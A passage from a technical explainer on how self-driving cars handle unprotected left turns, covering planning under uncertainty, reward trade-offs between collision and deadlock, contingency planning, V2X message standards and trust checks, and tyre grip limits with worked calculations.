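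The sum is why creeping can be the best action. Creeping brings little immediate reward, but the next observations may reveal what the oncoming driver intends and let the planner respond differently to each case. In the running example, a car creeping at 1 m/s needs about 0.6 m to stop, including the delay, so it can creep for more than 4 s before it has to commit. By then it needs only 3.1 s to clear the zone. However, creeping straight ahead can narrow the view past an opposing left-turner.

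An exact solution would take too long to compute, so Shu and colleagues search a tree of sampled futures and limit the car to three paths, which go straight and then turn sharply at different points. In their simulations, the car drove into the intersection, slowed and crept forward until it was clear which route the oncoming vehicle would take. It crossed about 1.5 s faster than with a single curved path, on which it had to stop completely.

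They also claim that the method guarantees safety, but their evidence is two simulated cases, each with perfect sensing and one oncoming vehicle moving at constant speed. The planner had to infer only where that vehicle was going, which is easier than inferring whether its driver will yield.

### Collision, deadlock and the weights between them

If the planner goes and the oncoming driver does not yield, the result can be a collision. If both wait, the result is deadlock. The weights in the planner's reward determine how much collision risk it accepts to avoid deadlock.

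Let *G* be the reward for completing the turn, *C* the penalty for a collision and *q* the probability of a collision if the car goes now. Suppose that waiting is safe but delays the turn by *n* steps. Going then has the higher expected reward if (1 − *q*)*G* − *qC* > γⁿ*G*, or

*q* < *G*(1 − γⁿ) / (*G* + *C*)

Shu and colleagues use a reward in which *G* and *C* are equal. If γ is 0.99 and waiting takes ten steps, the planner would accept a collision probability *q* of up to 4.8% to avoid the wait. This calculation assumes the value of γ and omits the smaller reward terms, but it shows that a penalty of four million can still be far too small. If the penalty were 1,000 times the reward, the limit on *q* would fall to about 0.01%, but the planner would reject many safe gaps because its predictions are rarely that certain.

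If the planner limits braking to 2 m/s² for the passengers' comfort, the car has to begin braking within 1.6 s of starting instead of 1.9 s. That leaves it less time to find out what the oncoming driver is doing.

*Game-Theoretic Risk-Shaped Reinforcement Learning for Safe Autonomous Driving* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that learns to maximize reward while keeping its expected risk below a fixed limit, instead of relying only on a penalty. The risk measure includes prediction uncertainty, which makes the car more cautious where its model is unreliable. But a limit on expected risk does not rule out a dangerous turn. Hu and colleagues note that constrained learning methods often fail to eliminate violations, because the remaining ones become too rare to learn from.

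### When the other driver reacts to the car

The oncoming vehicles in the tests by Shu and colleagues keep their speed whatever the turning car does. Real drivers react to the turning car, and game theory can model this. The 2025 survey *Scenario-based Decision-making Using Game Theory for Interactive Autonomous Driving* describes models that treat an intersection as a game of chicken.

| | Oncoming driver keeps going | Oncoming driver slows |
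|---|---|---|
| Car turns | Collision | The car goes first |
| Car waits | The oncoming driver goes first | Deadlock |

Each side prefers to go if the other yields and to yield if the other goes. The game therefore has two stable outcomes, and nothing in it determines which will occur. The oncoming driver has the right of way, but some drivers give it up.

*Game-Theoretic Modeling of Vehicle Unprotected Left Turns Considering Drivers' Bounded Rationality* (2025) describes a version of the game in which one driver moves first and the other responds. *Integrated Decision Making and Trajectory Planning for Autonomous Driving Under Multimodal Uncertainties* (2024) instead gives each driver a hidden type, aggressive or conservative. In its simulated left turns, the car crossed behind drivers who did not yield. All such planners depend on assumptions about what other drivers want, and Zheng, Zhang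 and colleagues warn in their review, *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), that errors in these assumptions strongly affect the results.

*Contingencies from Observations* (Rhinehart, He et al., 2021) explains why a planner should account for how other drivers react. A planner that commits to a fixed sequence of moves can only wait outside the intersection, because no quick fixed path is safe with both a driver who yields and one who does not. A better plan is to edge in, then turn or wait depending on what the other driver does.

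A planner that ignores the car's influence on the other driver never finds this option and tends to be underconfident. A planner that treats the other driver's response as something it controls becomes overconfident and may drive in front of someone who will not stop. Rhinehart and colleagues trained a model in which each vehicle influences the others at every step. It did much better on their simulated benchmark than planners with fixed sequences of actions, which failed.

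### A planner that tests whether the driver will yield

*Active Interaction-Aware Model Predictive Path Integral via Ego-Conditioned Generative Predictions* develops this idea with a planner that generates many random variations on its current plan and groups similar ones together. For each group, a neural network predicts several possible reactions by the surrounding vehicles and the probability of each. The planner then scores every variation on how well it follows the route, its speed and its collision risk, with a large penalty if the probability of a collision exceeds a limit. It averages the variations, giving the best-scoring ones the most weight, then carries out the first command of the resulting plan and starts again.

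The planner favours moves that reveal the other driver's intention, although nothing in the score explicitly rewards gathering information. If the car edges forward and the network predicts a clear response, the other vehicle's possible positions cover a smaller area, which tends to lower the calculated risk.

The paper compares the full method with four baseline planners in nuPlan, a driving simulator. Each of the five made 20 left turns across dense traffic, with simulated drivers who ranged from cooperative to uncooperative. All five used the same neural network and generated plans the same way, so they differed only in how they used the predictions. The table shows the paper's percentages as numbers of runs.

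| Planner | Predictions it uses | Collisions | Deadlocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | Several reactions to each plan, with changing probabilities | 0 | 1 |
| Baseline 1 | Several futures that ignore the car's plan | 1 | 3 |
| Baseline 2 | Reactions to the previous plan only | 1 | 2 |
| Baseline 3 | Only the likeliest reaction to each plan | 2 | 4 |
| Baseline 4 | Several reactions to each plan, with fixed probabilities | 2 | 6 |

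The full method had the fewest collisions and the fewest deadlocks. If this holds in larger tests, better prediction can reduce both, whereas changing the weights mostly reduces one while increasing the other.

Twenty runs are too few to rank planners that rarely fail, though they can reveal one that fails often. A planner with a true collision rate of 14% would still have a 5% chance of completing 20 runs without a collision (0.86²⁰ ≈ 0.05). If the full method and Baseline 4 were equally likely to collide, the same planner would have both of two collisions about half of the time. If they were equally likely to deadlock, seven deadlocks would split 6 to 1 or more unevenly about 9% of the time.

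The number of runs is uncertain. The paper also states 20 runs for a lane-merging test, but it gives success rates such as 56.25%, which is possible with 16 runs but not with 20. The simulated drivers followed a formula, so the results do not show how real drivers respond when a car edges towards them.

### How a wrong prediction gets through a faultless planner

The same paper tested the planners on merging from an on-ramp. Baselines 2, 3 and 4 collided in 25%, 20% and 15% of runs, while the full method had no collisions, although all four calculated collision risk in the same way. The paper attributes the baselines' collisions to predictions that were too optimistic about the approaching driver yielding. These predictions made the calculated risk too low, even though the calculation itself was correct.

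The same thing can happen in the left turn. Suppose the planner starts the turn only if the probability of a collision is below 1%. For the oncoming car 73 m away, the prediction software gives a 99.5% chance that the driver will yield, so the planner calculates a risk of 0.5% and starts the turn. If only 90% of drivers in this situation actually yield, the risk is 10%. A test of the planner alone would find no fault, because the planner made the right choice for the input it received. A test of the prediction software alone might also miss the error if it averages over thousands of ordinary encounters in which the oncoming driver's choice hardly matters.

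The car can also correctly predict that the oncoming driver will yield but be wrong about the timing. In the earlier calculation, the driver braked from the start, and the oncoming car arrived after 6.3 s. If the driver brakes just as hard but only in response to the turning car's movement, with a reaction time of 0.65 s, the oncoming car arrives after 4.8 s, and the margin shrinks from 1.7 s to 0.2 s.

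### Keeping a way out

Contingency planning reduces the damage that a wrong prediction can do. The planner prepares a separate response for each predicted future and keeps all of them possible until it can tell which future is happening. Zheng and colleagues describe the result as a tree with a shared trunk, which the car follows first, and a branch for each future. In simplified form, the planner solves this problem:

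minimise Σ *w*ᵢ × cost of branch *i*

subject to two conditions. Every branch must be safe in its own future, and all branches must use the same commands until the car can tell the futures apart. The weights *w*ᵢ can reflect the probabilities, but they affect only the cost. A 90% chance that the driver yields therefore does not excuse a plan that crashes in the other 10% of cases.

In the running example, the trunk can last no longer than 1.9 s, and the self-driving car must choose a branch using sensor data captured by 1.4 s. With the oncoming car 73 m away, the self-driving car can start to move, ready to continue or brake. If the oncoming driver was braking from the start, the speed estimate will have fallen by about 3 m/s at 1.4 s, and the self-driving car can continue. If the driver brakes only in response to the self-driving car, the estimate will have fallen by about 0.7 m/s, which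 raises the probability of yielding from 50% to 90%. Zheng and colleagues give 95% as an example of when a planner might treat an intention as settled. At 90%, the self-driving car should still brake, or it should creep from the start to gain more time.

The method also works when the self-driving car is the one going straight. In a test in *Comprehensive Reactive Safety* (2022), an oncoming car turns left and may fail to yield. The planner prepares both to proceed and to give way before it is clear which will be necessary.

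*Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst* (2026) turns the idea into a rule that the planner applies at every step. The car takes the next step of its preferred plan only if a safe fallback will still exist afterwards. Otherwise, it follows the fallback it found one step earlier. If the car starts in a safe state and the planner accounts for every movement other road users could make, a safe option always remains.

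In a left turn, the car's fallback is to stop short of the conflict zone until it reaches the commit point, after which it must be able to clear the zone before any oncoming vehicle could arrive. Zheng and colleagues point out that reacting to a hazard is useless once every available action leads to failure. In this turn, that happens when the car can neither stop nor clear the zone in time.

A long gap keeps the car out of that state. An oncoming driver who starts at 40 mph and accelerates at 2 m/s² covers 104 m before the turning car is clear, and the 6.1 s threshold requires a gap of almost 110 m at that starting speed. Contingency planning is therefore most useful for shorter gaps, which the simple rule rejects even though some of them would turn out to be safe.

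Contingency planning can slow the car down because it prepares for unlikely futures. In simulated lane changes, *RACP* (2024) compared a contingency planner that updates its probabilities with one that does not. The planner without updates changed lanes safely in every experiment but drove more conservatively.

The planner also protects only against the futures in its tree. If each of five oncoming drivers may or may not yield, there are 32 combinations, and a planner that leaves some out to save time may leave out the one that occurs. *Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst* considers only movements that traffic rules allow, and formal safe-distance rules also rely on assumptions about how others drive. A speeding driver may fall outside these limits, and so may a car hidden behind the opposing left-turner if the planner assumes the road it can't see is empty.

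## Messages from other vehicles and the roadside

A self-driving car can learn by radio about an oncoming vehicle that its sensors cannot see, such as one hidden behind a van. The oncoming vehicle broadcasts its position and speed, and the turning car adds that vehicle to its list of objects. This only works if the oncoming vehicle has a radio, and the turning car has to decide how much to trust the broadcast.

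### What vehicles can tell each other

*V2X Communications Message Set Dictionary* (2022), standard J2735 from the engineering association SAE International, specifies the messages that V2X systems exchange. The most useful one for the left turn is the basic safety message. The US Department of Transportation (USDOT) describes its two parts, based on the 2009 edition. Part 1 contains the vehicle's position, heading, speed, acceleration, steering wheel angle and size. Part 2 contains optional items that the vehicle adds when an event triggers them.

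Vehicles send Part 1 about 10 times a second over a range of roughly 1,000 m, which a car at 40 mph takes 56 s to cover. The turning car in the running example needs information only about traffic within 110 m, so the range is ample even if buildings and other vehicles shorten it.

Each lost message makes the oncoming car's last reported position another 0.1 s older, which is 1.8 m of travel at 40 mph. The turning car's own sensor data may be no more current. Preparing sensor data and running perception took 372 ms on He and Shi's vehicle. The message also includes the oncoming car's own measurement of its speed, so the turning car does not need ten lidar scans to estimate it.

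Another SAE standard, J3216, covers cooperative driving automation (CDA), in which vehicles and roadside equipment exchange messages to support automated driving. It divides cooperation into four classes. FAME's *CDA cooperation classes* (2024), an entry in an EU-funded dictionary of automated driving, reproduces the definition from the standard's 2021 edition. Related entries give a slogan for each class.

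| Class | Slogan | Example in the left turn |
|---|---|---|
| A: status-sharing | "Here I am, and here is what I see" | The oncoming car broadcasts its position and speed, and the objects it detects |
| B: intent-sharing | "This is what I plan to do" | The oncoming car broadcasts that it will go straight on at 40 mph |
| C: agreement-seeking | "Let's do this together" | The turning car asks the oncoming car to slow down, and it accepts |
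| D: prescriptive | "I will do as directed" | An ambulance orders the oncoming car to stop |

Class A covers both a vehicle's own state and the objects it detects, which need different messages. SAE International's *V2X Sensor-Sharing for Cooperative and Automated Driving* (J3224, 2022) defines how vehicles and roadside units describe detected objects. *Intelligent Transport Systems (ITS); Vehicular Communications; Manoeuvre Coordination Service (MCS)* (2024), from the European telecommunications standards body ETSI, lists the European equivalents, which are cooperative awareness messages for a vehicle's own state and collective perception messages for other objects. A sender needs special permission from an authority to use Class D, according to the same document.

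The classes differ in what the receiver must do. According to FAME's *Intent-sharing cooperation* (2024), a vehicle does not have to act on another's plan. FAME's *Agreement-seeking cooperation* (2025) adds that vehicles may depart from an agreed plan, so each must still drive competently whatever the others do. J3216 does not consider Class C planning for cars with human drivers. Under this standard, the turning car therefore cannot negotiate with a human-driven car, although a human-driven car with a radio can broadcast its speed.

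### What a message adds when the oncoming car is hidden

In the running example, the opposing car turning left hides the oncoming lane beyond 52 m, so the self-driving car cannot see far enough to confirm the 6.1 s gap it needs.

Suppose a hidden car 80 m away broadcasts a speed of 40 mph. It will arrive in 4.5 s, so the planner waits. If the car is 150 m away, it will arrive in 8.4 s. That is long enough to make the turn, but the planner still cannot safely go, because a car without a radio could be driving ahead of it in the hidden stretch. A message about the sender's own position can give the planner a reason to wait, but it cannot show that the road is clear. Receiving no message doesn't show that either, since a hidden car may have no radio.

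Shared sensor data can resolve this, because the sender also reports cars that have no radio. *Selective Cooperative Perception via Blind Spot Reasoning and Agentic Dialogue* (2026) describes a case with the same geometry. The system detected that an oncoming vehicle turning left was causing a high-risk blind spot, and it requested information from connected vehicles. After they confirmed that the blind spot was empty, the car turned. In the running example, the confirmation would have to cover the lane from 52 m to 110 m and be recent, since a car at 40 mph could drive 18 m into that stretch in one second.

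A roadside camera with a radio can provide the same information, and then only the turning car needs a receiver. If both cars need a radio, coverage is much lower. The table assumes that radios are spread randomly among cars.

| Share of cars with a radio | Encounters covered if one particular car needs a radio | Encounters covered if both cars need one |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 1% |
| 50% | 50% | 25% |
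| 90% | 90% | 81% |

A robotaxi operator can put a radio in all its cars, so the middle column applies to their encounters with other traffic. But two hidden cars may be approaching, and the planner needs to know about both. If 90% of cars have a radio, both will have one 81% of the time.

In *An Empirical Analysis of Cooperative Perception for Occlusion Risk Mitigation*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026) used recorded traffic to estimate the benefit. The recordings came from intersections in four Chinese cities and several types of road in the Waymo Open Dataset. At each moment, they determined which road users could see each other and calculated a risk for each pair with a blocked view. They added up this risk, which rises with relative speed and falls with the square of the distance, for as long as the view stayed blocked. At the Chinese intersections, most conflicts between vehicles came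 from unprotected left turns.

They then simulated vehicles sharing what they detected with other vehicles that had radios. The next table shows how much risk between vehicles remained at the four Chinese intersections, based on the average of the worst 10% of cases. The last column applies the calculation above, in which both cars need a radio.

| Share of vehicles with a radio | Risk remaining | Encounters not covered |
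|---|---|---|
| 25% | 85–92% | 94% |
| 50% | 65–82% | 75% |
| 75% | 37–64% | 44% |
| 90% | 22–42% | 19% |
| 100% | 0–1% | 0% |

The simple calculation matches the simulation fairly well, and both show that most of the benefit comes only when a large share of vehicles have radios. The intersection in Changchun, where traffic was dense, still had 42% of its original risk when 90% of vehicles had radios. On a merging lane in the Waymo data, about a quarter of the risk remained even at 100%, because some vehicles were in places that no other vehicle could see.

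For these results, Wang and colleagues optimistically assumed that radio messages arrive instantly and pass from vehicle to vehicle. Their vehicles' sensors also had a range of only 75 m, less than the 110 m that the running example needs. The risk score measures exposure to unseen vehicles, so a 50% lower score does not mean 50% fewer crashes.

To get the benefits sooner, Wang and colleagues propose that connected vehicles also send warnings to those without V2X. In their simulation, this worked better with 25% of vehicles connected than sharing only among connected vehicles did with 75%, and the benefits levelled off at 50%. Drivers without V2X would still need some kind of receiver and would have to react in time.

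### A controller for turning in front of a connected driver

A message is useful only if the car's decision, planning and control systems can respond to it in time. *Safe Decision and Control of Connected Automated Vehicles*, by Oh, Zhang and colleagues at the University of Michigan and Ford (2020), describes a left-turn controller designed around this problem. The self-driving car turns in front of one oncoming car, which has a human driver and a V2X radio.

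Six numbers describe the two cars: the turning car's two coordinates, heading and speed, and the oncoming car's distance and speed. Searching through every combination would be slow, so Oh and colleagues reduce the problem to three numbers: how far the turning car has moved along its path, its speed, and the time. They can do this because the planner produced almost the same path when they reran it from points partway through the turn.

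For the oncoming car, only two moments matter: when its front bumper reaches the conflict zone and when its rear bumper leaves. If the front bumper is a distance *D* from the zone, and the car has speed *v* and constant acceleration *a*, it arrives after

*T* = (−*v* + √(*v*² + 2*aD*)) / *a*

or simply *D*/*v* if it is not accelerating. On a graph of the turning car's position, speed and time, the conflict is a box. The turning car enters the box if any part of it is in the conflict zone while the oncoming car is there too.

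The safety measure follows from this:

time of share = time when the turning car's rear leaves the zone − *T*

The value is negative when the turning car leaves the zone before the oncoming car arrives, and positive when both cars could be in the zone together.

The system has four parts. A predictor calculates when the oncoming car will arrive, a decision maker chooses whether to turn, a planner finds the fastest trajectory, and a controller follows it. In most designs, information passes only in that order. Here, the controller also simulates how the car will respond, including the delay in its powertrain, and sends the resulting time of share back to the decision maker, which can then cancel the turn.

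Cancelling does not mean braking at once. The car first holds its speed, in case the prediction improves, until it reaches what Oh and colleagues call the point of no return, which is the commit point in the running example. They calculate it cautiously, assuming that the car keeps accelerating at 5 m/s² during a 0.5 s delay and only then brakes at 8 m/s². With these values, the highest speed from which it can still stop at a distance *D* before the zone is

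*v* = √(26 + 16*D*) − 6.5

This gives 5.1 m/s at the start, 6.8 m before the zone, and 2.5 m/s at half that distance.

To get realistic decisions, Oh and colleagues asked two people to drive the turning car on a test track while another car approached at different speeds and distances. They used a machine-learning method to draw a line between each driver's decisions to turn and to wait. One driver had racing experience and accepted much shorter gaps than the other.

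The planner and controller were tested only in simulation. An oncoming car travelling at 12.5 m/s (28 mph) with its front 40 m from the zone arrives in 3.2 s. On the racing driver's line, the planned trajectory cleared the zone in time, but with the 0.5 s delay the turning car was still inside when the other car arrived. A version without the feedback would have gone ahead, while the version with it calculated before the start that both cars would be in the zone at once, and would have waited. At 11.5 m/s, the oncoming car takes 3.5 s to arrive, and the turning car cleared the zone despite the delay.

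The planner worked correctly in both cases. It planned for a car that responds immediately, and only the controller had a model of the delay.

Oh and colleagues also simulated lost messages in the 11.5 m/s case. When messages stop, the predictor uses the worst case, in which the oncoming driver is accelerating at 5 m/s². If they stop 0.9 s after the start, when the oncoming car is about 30 m away, the predicted time to arrival falls from 2.6 s to 1.8 s. The time of share becomes positive, so the turning car stops accelerating.

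When messages were lost for 0.3 s, or three messages at 10 a second, the time of share became negative again after they returned, and the car finished the turn. When they were lost for 0.6 s, or six messages, the car reached the point of no return before that could happen, so it braked hard and stopped short of the zone.

This design handles late data well because it can cancel a decision while there is still room to stop. But it leaves almost no margin for other errors, because the time of share only has to be below zero, whereas the running example adds a 1.5 s margin. The 3.5 s gap is also shorter than most drivers accept. Drivers filmed by Ragland and colleagues accepted only 15% of 4.1 s gaps. The predictor assumes that the oncoming driver will not react to the turning car, and the tests included only one oncoming car, which always had a radio.

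### Agreeing on a turn

Two automated cars can also negotiate the gap. SAE International's *Application Protocol and Requirements for Maneuver Sharing and Coordinating Service* (2023), or J3186, defines messages for this. Molina-Masegosa, Avedisov and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Target Maneuver Coordinations*, describe a version that follows the SAE and ETSI principles. Applied to the left turn, it works like this:

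1. Both cars broadcast their planned paths at least once a second.
2. The turning car sends a request every 100 ms. If it gets no answer within 0.5 s, it gives up.
3. The oncoming car accepts with a response, or refuses by continuing with its own plan.
4. The turning car sends confirmations and the oncoming car sends status messages, both every 100 ms, until the manoeuvre ends or runs out of time.

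In the simulated lane changes that Molina-Masegosa and colleagues studied, the cooperating vehicle brakes at 2 m/s² for one second and then holds its new speed. The same small adjustment would help in the left turn. Suppose an oncoming automated car is 105 m away at 40 mph when the turning car sends its request. If the exchange takes 0.3 s, the oncoming car is 99.6 m away when it ends. At a steady speed it would arrive in 5.6 s, which is below the 6.1 s threshold. If it slows as agreed, it arrives in 6.2 s, and the turning car can go.

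The turning car starts its part of the agreed maneuver when it receives the response, but the oncoming car starts only when it receives the confirmation. If the confirmation is lost, the turning car may go while the oncoming car keeps its speed. A cautious planner would wait for a status message, or check that the oncoming car is slowing, before the turning car passes the commit point.

Sharing plans also makes the negotiations more reliable. Molina-Masegosa, Avedisov and colleagues (2025), in *Importance of Intent-Sharing for V2X-based Maneuver Coordination*, simulated highway lane changes and compared vehicles that knew each other's plans with vehicles that assumed constant speeds. Knowing the plans raised the share of negotiated lane changes that succeeded from 57% to 85% at 15 vehicles per kilometre per lane, and from 41% to 79% at 25.

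Most of this improvement came from vehicles starting fewer lane changes that later failed. At the lower density, successful lane changes rose only from 4.1 to 4.4 per vehicle per hour, while failed ones fell from 3.1 to 0.7. The simulation also gave intent-sharing an advantage, because vehicles computed each other's plans with the same driving model that controlled their movement. J3186 makes intent-sharing optional.

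The 2026 paper adds that a vehicle should consider more than one partner. If the nearest vehicle could not make room, the next one behind it often could, and 20–30% of the negotiations used that option. The simulations did not include a left turn, but a car turning left could likewise ask the second oncoming car to open a gap behind the first. Neither SAE nor ETSI specifies how to choose a partner.

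### When radio and sensors disagree

The turning car can treat a message as another measurement and combine it with lidar and radar data in the tracking filter. *Beyond Line of Sight* (Antonopoulos, Bolovinou and colleagues, 2026) uses a grid instead. Each cell stores a probability of being occupied and a measure of uncertainty, and observations from several vehicles update both. The uncertainty helps the planner distinguish observed cells from unobserved ones.

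Before combining a position from a message with one from radar, the car has to decide whether they belong to the same vehicle. Suppose the message position has a standard deviation of 1.5 m and the radar position 0.5 m. If the errors are independent, the difference between the positions has a standard deviation of √(1.5² + 0.5²) ≈ 1.6 m. A difference of 2 m is consistent with a single vehicle, so the filter averages the positions, giving the radar 90% of the weight. A difference of 10 m is more than six standard deviations, so the message may be faulty or there may be two vehicles. Until the car can tell which, it is safest to keep both positions and plan for whichever would arrive first.

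Communication problems were common at the 2016 Grand Cooperative Driving Challenge in the Netherlands, where ten European teams competed with real automated cars. In one test, two competitors had to give way to a third vehicle at a T-junction. *The experience of DRIVERTIVE -DRIVERless cooperaTIve VEhicle- team in the 2016 GCDC* (Parra, Izquierdo and colleagues, 2017) reports that the cars sent 25 messages a second, 2.5 times the standard rate. In another test, which involved merging two lines of vehicles, the DRIVERTIVE team received nothing from some cars for more than 400 ms, long enough for a car at 40 mph to travel over 7 m. Parra and colleagues suspect that the higher rate had overloaded the radio channel, so sending more messages may have made the information more out of date.

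The GPS positions in the messages also drifted. Parra and colleagues combined the messages with radar data in a Kalman filter, but in the merging test they ended up relying on radar for positions and using messages only to negotiate. A single missing message could block the negotiation, so they gave their software ways to continue or back out. At the T-junction, the vehicle with priority sent reliable messages, and their car gave way as planned.

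If a late message has an accurate timestamp, the car can correct for the delay as it does with its own sensor data. False messages, which may come from a faulty sensor or from someone who wants to mislead other vehicles, are harder to handle. As a partial defence, the sender digitally signs each message with a secret key, and the receiver checks the signature using a certificate from a trusted authority. This exposes forged and altered messages, but a car with a faulty GPS receiver can still sign a wrong position.

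The receiver therefore also checks whether the content is plausible. A car at 40 mph should move 1.8 m between messages sent 0.1 s apart, and a jump of 20 m would require a speed of 200 m/s. If a message places a car 40 m away in full view and neither lidar nor radar detects it, the message is probably wrong. These checks are weakest for a car hidden behind an oncoming vehicle that is also turning left, because the self-driving car has no measurement of its own to compare with the message.

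As with the car's own detections, missing a real vehicle is more dangerous than waiting for one that isn't there. One unconfirmed message reporting a vehicle can therefore be enough reason for the planner to wait, but it should need much stronger evidence, such as agreement between independent senders, to treat a hidden lane as clear. The planner also needs a way to discount a sender whose reported cars never appear, or false warnings could keep it waiting indefinitely.

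Faults in the car's own radio need a similar rule. NITTEC's *Vehicle Basic Safety Communication Functional Object*, part of a regional transport plan in the United States, requires a V2V application to enter a fail-safe mode when critical components fail, so that it can no longer influence the vehicle. The car would then have to make the left turn using only its own sensors, and wait if they cannot see far enough.

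### Deployment and rules

In the United States, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration proposed in 2017 to require V2V radios in new cars, but withdrew the proposal in 2023. Cars originally sent the basic safety message over a short-range system related to Wi-Fi. In 2024, the Federal Communications Commission adopted rules for moving the 5.9 GHz band to cellular V2X, which uses mobile-phone technology but can send messages directly between vehicles. Two cars with different radio systems cannot exchange messages, even if the content of their messages is the same.

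Europe has had a similar dispute. The European Commission drafted common rules in 2019 that favoured the Wi-Fi-based system, but the member states rejected them. Volkswagen fitted that system to its eighth-generation Golf anyway. The standards for negotiating manoeuvres are less mature, and Molina-Masegosa and colleagues wrote in 2026 that SAE and ETSI were still developing them.

China has concentrated more on roadside equipment and cellular V2X. In 2024, the government selected 20 cities and groups of cities for pilot projects that connect vehicles, roads and cloud computing. The country also has its own message set. *Specification of Chinese Vehicle-2-X Message* (2022), published by AUTOSAR, an international partnership that standardises vehicle software, includes a basic safety message, messages from roadside units, signal timing and maps. Roadside messages can help a turning car even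 if the oncoming cars have no radios.

Commercial robotaxis cannot depend on V2V while they share the road with cars that do not have it. Waymo, for example, equips its cars with lidar, radar and cameras so that they can drive without messages from other vehicles. The cars contact remote staff over mobile networks, but this is separate from V2V. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Cooperative Driving Automation* (2025), the current edition of J3216, states in its scope that it does not imply that automated driving needs cooperation to be safe.

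Messages could still prevent some crashes that onboard sensors cannot. *Enhanced Cooperative Perception Through Asynchronous Vehicle to Infrastructure Framework with Delay Mitigation* (2025) describes a collision in which a driver ran a red light and hit the side of a Waymo car. A vehicle in the next lane had blocked the Waymo car's view. The paper recreates the crash in a simulator to show how roadside sensors could reveal the hidden driver. But the simulated self-driving car stays at the stop line throughout, so the test does not show whether the warning would have arrived early enough for a moving car to stop.

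## Steering and braking share the same tyres

A warning about a hidden vehicle or a pedestrian helps only if the car can still stop in time, and a turning car cannot brake as hard as one going straight. The same tyres supply the sideways force that turns the car and the backward force that slows it, so the more grip the turn uses, the less remains for braking.

### Following the planned path

Many self-driving cars follow the planned path and the planned speed separately. On the test car in *Lateral control for autonomous vehicles* (2023), one controller sets the throttle and brake pedals from the speed error, and another sets the steering wheel from the car's sideways distance to the path. Both update 20 times a second.

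A steering command usually combines feedforward, which is the angle that the curve itself requires, with feedback, which corrects the remaining error. Van der Ploeg, Wouters and colleagues (2022), in *Functional Architecture and Implementation of an Autonomous Emergency Steering System*, calculate the feedforward angle as

δ = (*L* + *Kv*²) / *r*

Here *L* is the wheelbase, *r* is the radius of the curve, *v* is the speed, and *K* describes how much the car tends to run wide as it goes faster. At low speed, a car with a 2.9 m wheelbase must turn its front wheels about 2.9/12 = 0.24 radians, or 14°, to follow an arc of 12 m radius.

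The feedback depends on the sideways error, the heading error and how fast each is changing. If the controller adds 0.1 radians of steering angle per metre of sideways error and the car is 0.2 m outside the arc, the front wheels turn by about one more degree. A stronger correction brings the car back sooner but can make it weave.

Controlling steering and speed separately is simple, but *Control Strategies for Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) considers it suitable only for uniform driving conditions, because steering and speed affect each other. One remedy is for the steering controller to take account of speed and acceleration. In the simulations of *Longitudinal-Motion-Aware Lateral Control for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), controllers that did this removed an initial sideways error much faster than a feedforward controller did. But better tracking cannot help when the steering and braking commands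 together need more grip than the road offers.

### The grip limit

Friction limits the car's combined acceleration:

*a*ₓ² + *a*ᵧ² ≤ (μ*g*)²

In this formula, *a*ₓ is the acceleration or braking along the car's direction of travel, *a*ᵧ is the sideways acceleration, μ is the friction coefficient between tyre and road, and *g* is 9.81 m/s². *VLM-CASE* (2026) describes this as a single budget for steering and braking. Engineers call this limit the friction circle because the allowed combinations fill a circle on a graph of the two accelerations.

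Suppose the car is turning left on an arc of 12 m radius at 6 m/s when a pedestrian steps into the crosswalk at the exit. The turn alone requires a sideways acceleration of *v*²/*r* = 36/12 = 3 m/s². This leaves at most √((μ*g*)² − 3²) m/s² for braking.

| Case | Total grip | Left for braking | Distance to stop from 6 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry road, μ = 0.9 | 8.8 m/s² | 8.3 m/s² | 2.2 m |
| Slippery road, μ = 0.4 | 3.9 m/s² | 2.5 m/s² | 7.1 m |
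| What the planner assumes | – | 6 m/s² | 3.0 m |

The planner's assumption is safe on the dry road, but on the slippery one the car stops about 4 m beyond the planned point. The 7.1 m stopping distance is for constant braking. A good controller can shorten it by braking harder as the car slows, because the turn then needs less grip. If the controller uses all the available grip throughout, the distance is (*r*/2) × arcsin(*v*²/(*r*μ*g*)), or 5.2 m, which is still 2.2 m too long.

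If the controllers still command 6 m/s² of braking during the turn, the tyres would have to supply √(6² + 3²) = 6.7 m/s², far more than the 3.9 m/s² available. The tyres begin to slide, and the anti-lock brakes release pressure to keep the wheels rotating. The car then takes longer to stop, runs wide, or both. At μ = 0.3, the car could not hold this arc at 6 m/s even without braking.

Speeding up also uses grip. Accelerating at 2 m/s² on the same arc at 6 m/s requires a combined acceleration of 3.6 m/s², which is 92% of the limit at μ = 0.4.

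The formula treats the car as one large tyre, but each tyre has its own limit, μ times the load it carries, and braking changes that load. With the centre of gravity 0.6 m above the road, braking at 6 m/s² moves about 13% of the car's weight from the rear tyres to the front ones. *Traction Adaptive Motion Planning at the Limits of Handling* (2020) notes that the circle only approximates a tyre's true limit, so a planner should keep some grip in reserve.

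### Dividing the work among the actuators

A car can turn by steering, but also by braking the wheels on one side. Braking the left wheels harder creates a turning moment to the left. With separate electric motors, a car can also drive the right wheels while braking the left ones, which turns it without slowing it down. Control allocation decides how much each actuator should do. Mazzilli, De Pinto and colleagues (2021), in *Integrated chassis control*, review many versions, which broadly work like this:

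1. A high-level controller calculates what the whole car needs, such as a total braking force and a turning moment. These targets form a vector τ.
2. A matrix *B* describes what each actuator contributes. If *U* lists the actuator commands, their combined effect is *BU*.
3. The system sets limits on each command and on how fast it can change, based on the actuator's strength, the available grip and any faults.
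4. An optimiser chooses the commands.

In simplified form, the optimiser solves

minimise ‖*Q*(τ − *BU*)‖² + ‖*W*(*U* − *U*ₚ)‖²

within the limits from step 3. The first term penalises missing the targets, and *Q* sets which target matters most. The second penalises departing from the preferred commands *U*ₚ, for example by using the brakes when steering would do.

Take a 2,000 kg car whose left and right wheels are 1.6 m apart. To slow at 2 m/s², it needs 4,000 N of braking. It has also begun to run wide and needs an extra turning moment of 1,600 N·m to the left. If *F*_L and *F*_R are the braking forces on each side and *M*_S is the extra moment from steering, the targets are

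*F*_L + *F*_R = 4,000 and *M*_S + 0.8(*F*_L − *F*_R) = 1,600

With three unknowns and only two equations, there are many solutions. The table gives the one for an allocator that uses steering first and adds uneven braking only when necessary.

| Condition of the steering | Moment from steering | Left brakes | Right brakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 1,600 N·m | 2,000 N | 2,000 N |
| Can add only half the moment | 800 N·m | 2,500 N | 1,500 N |
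| Stuck at its current angle | 0 | 3,000 N | 1,000 N |

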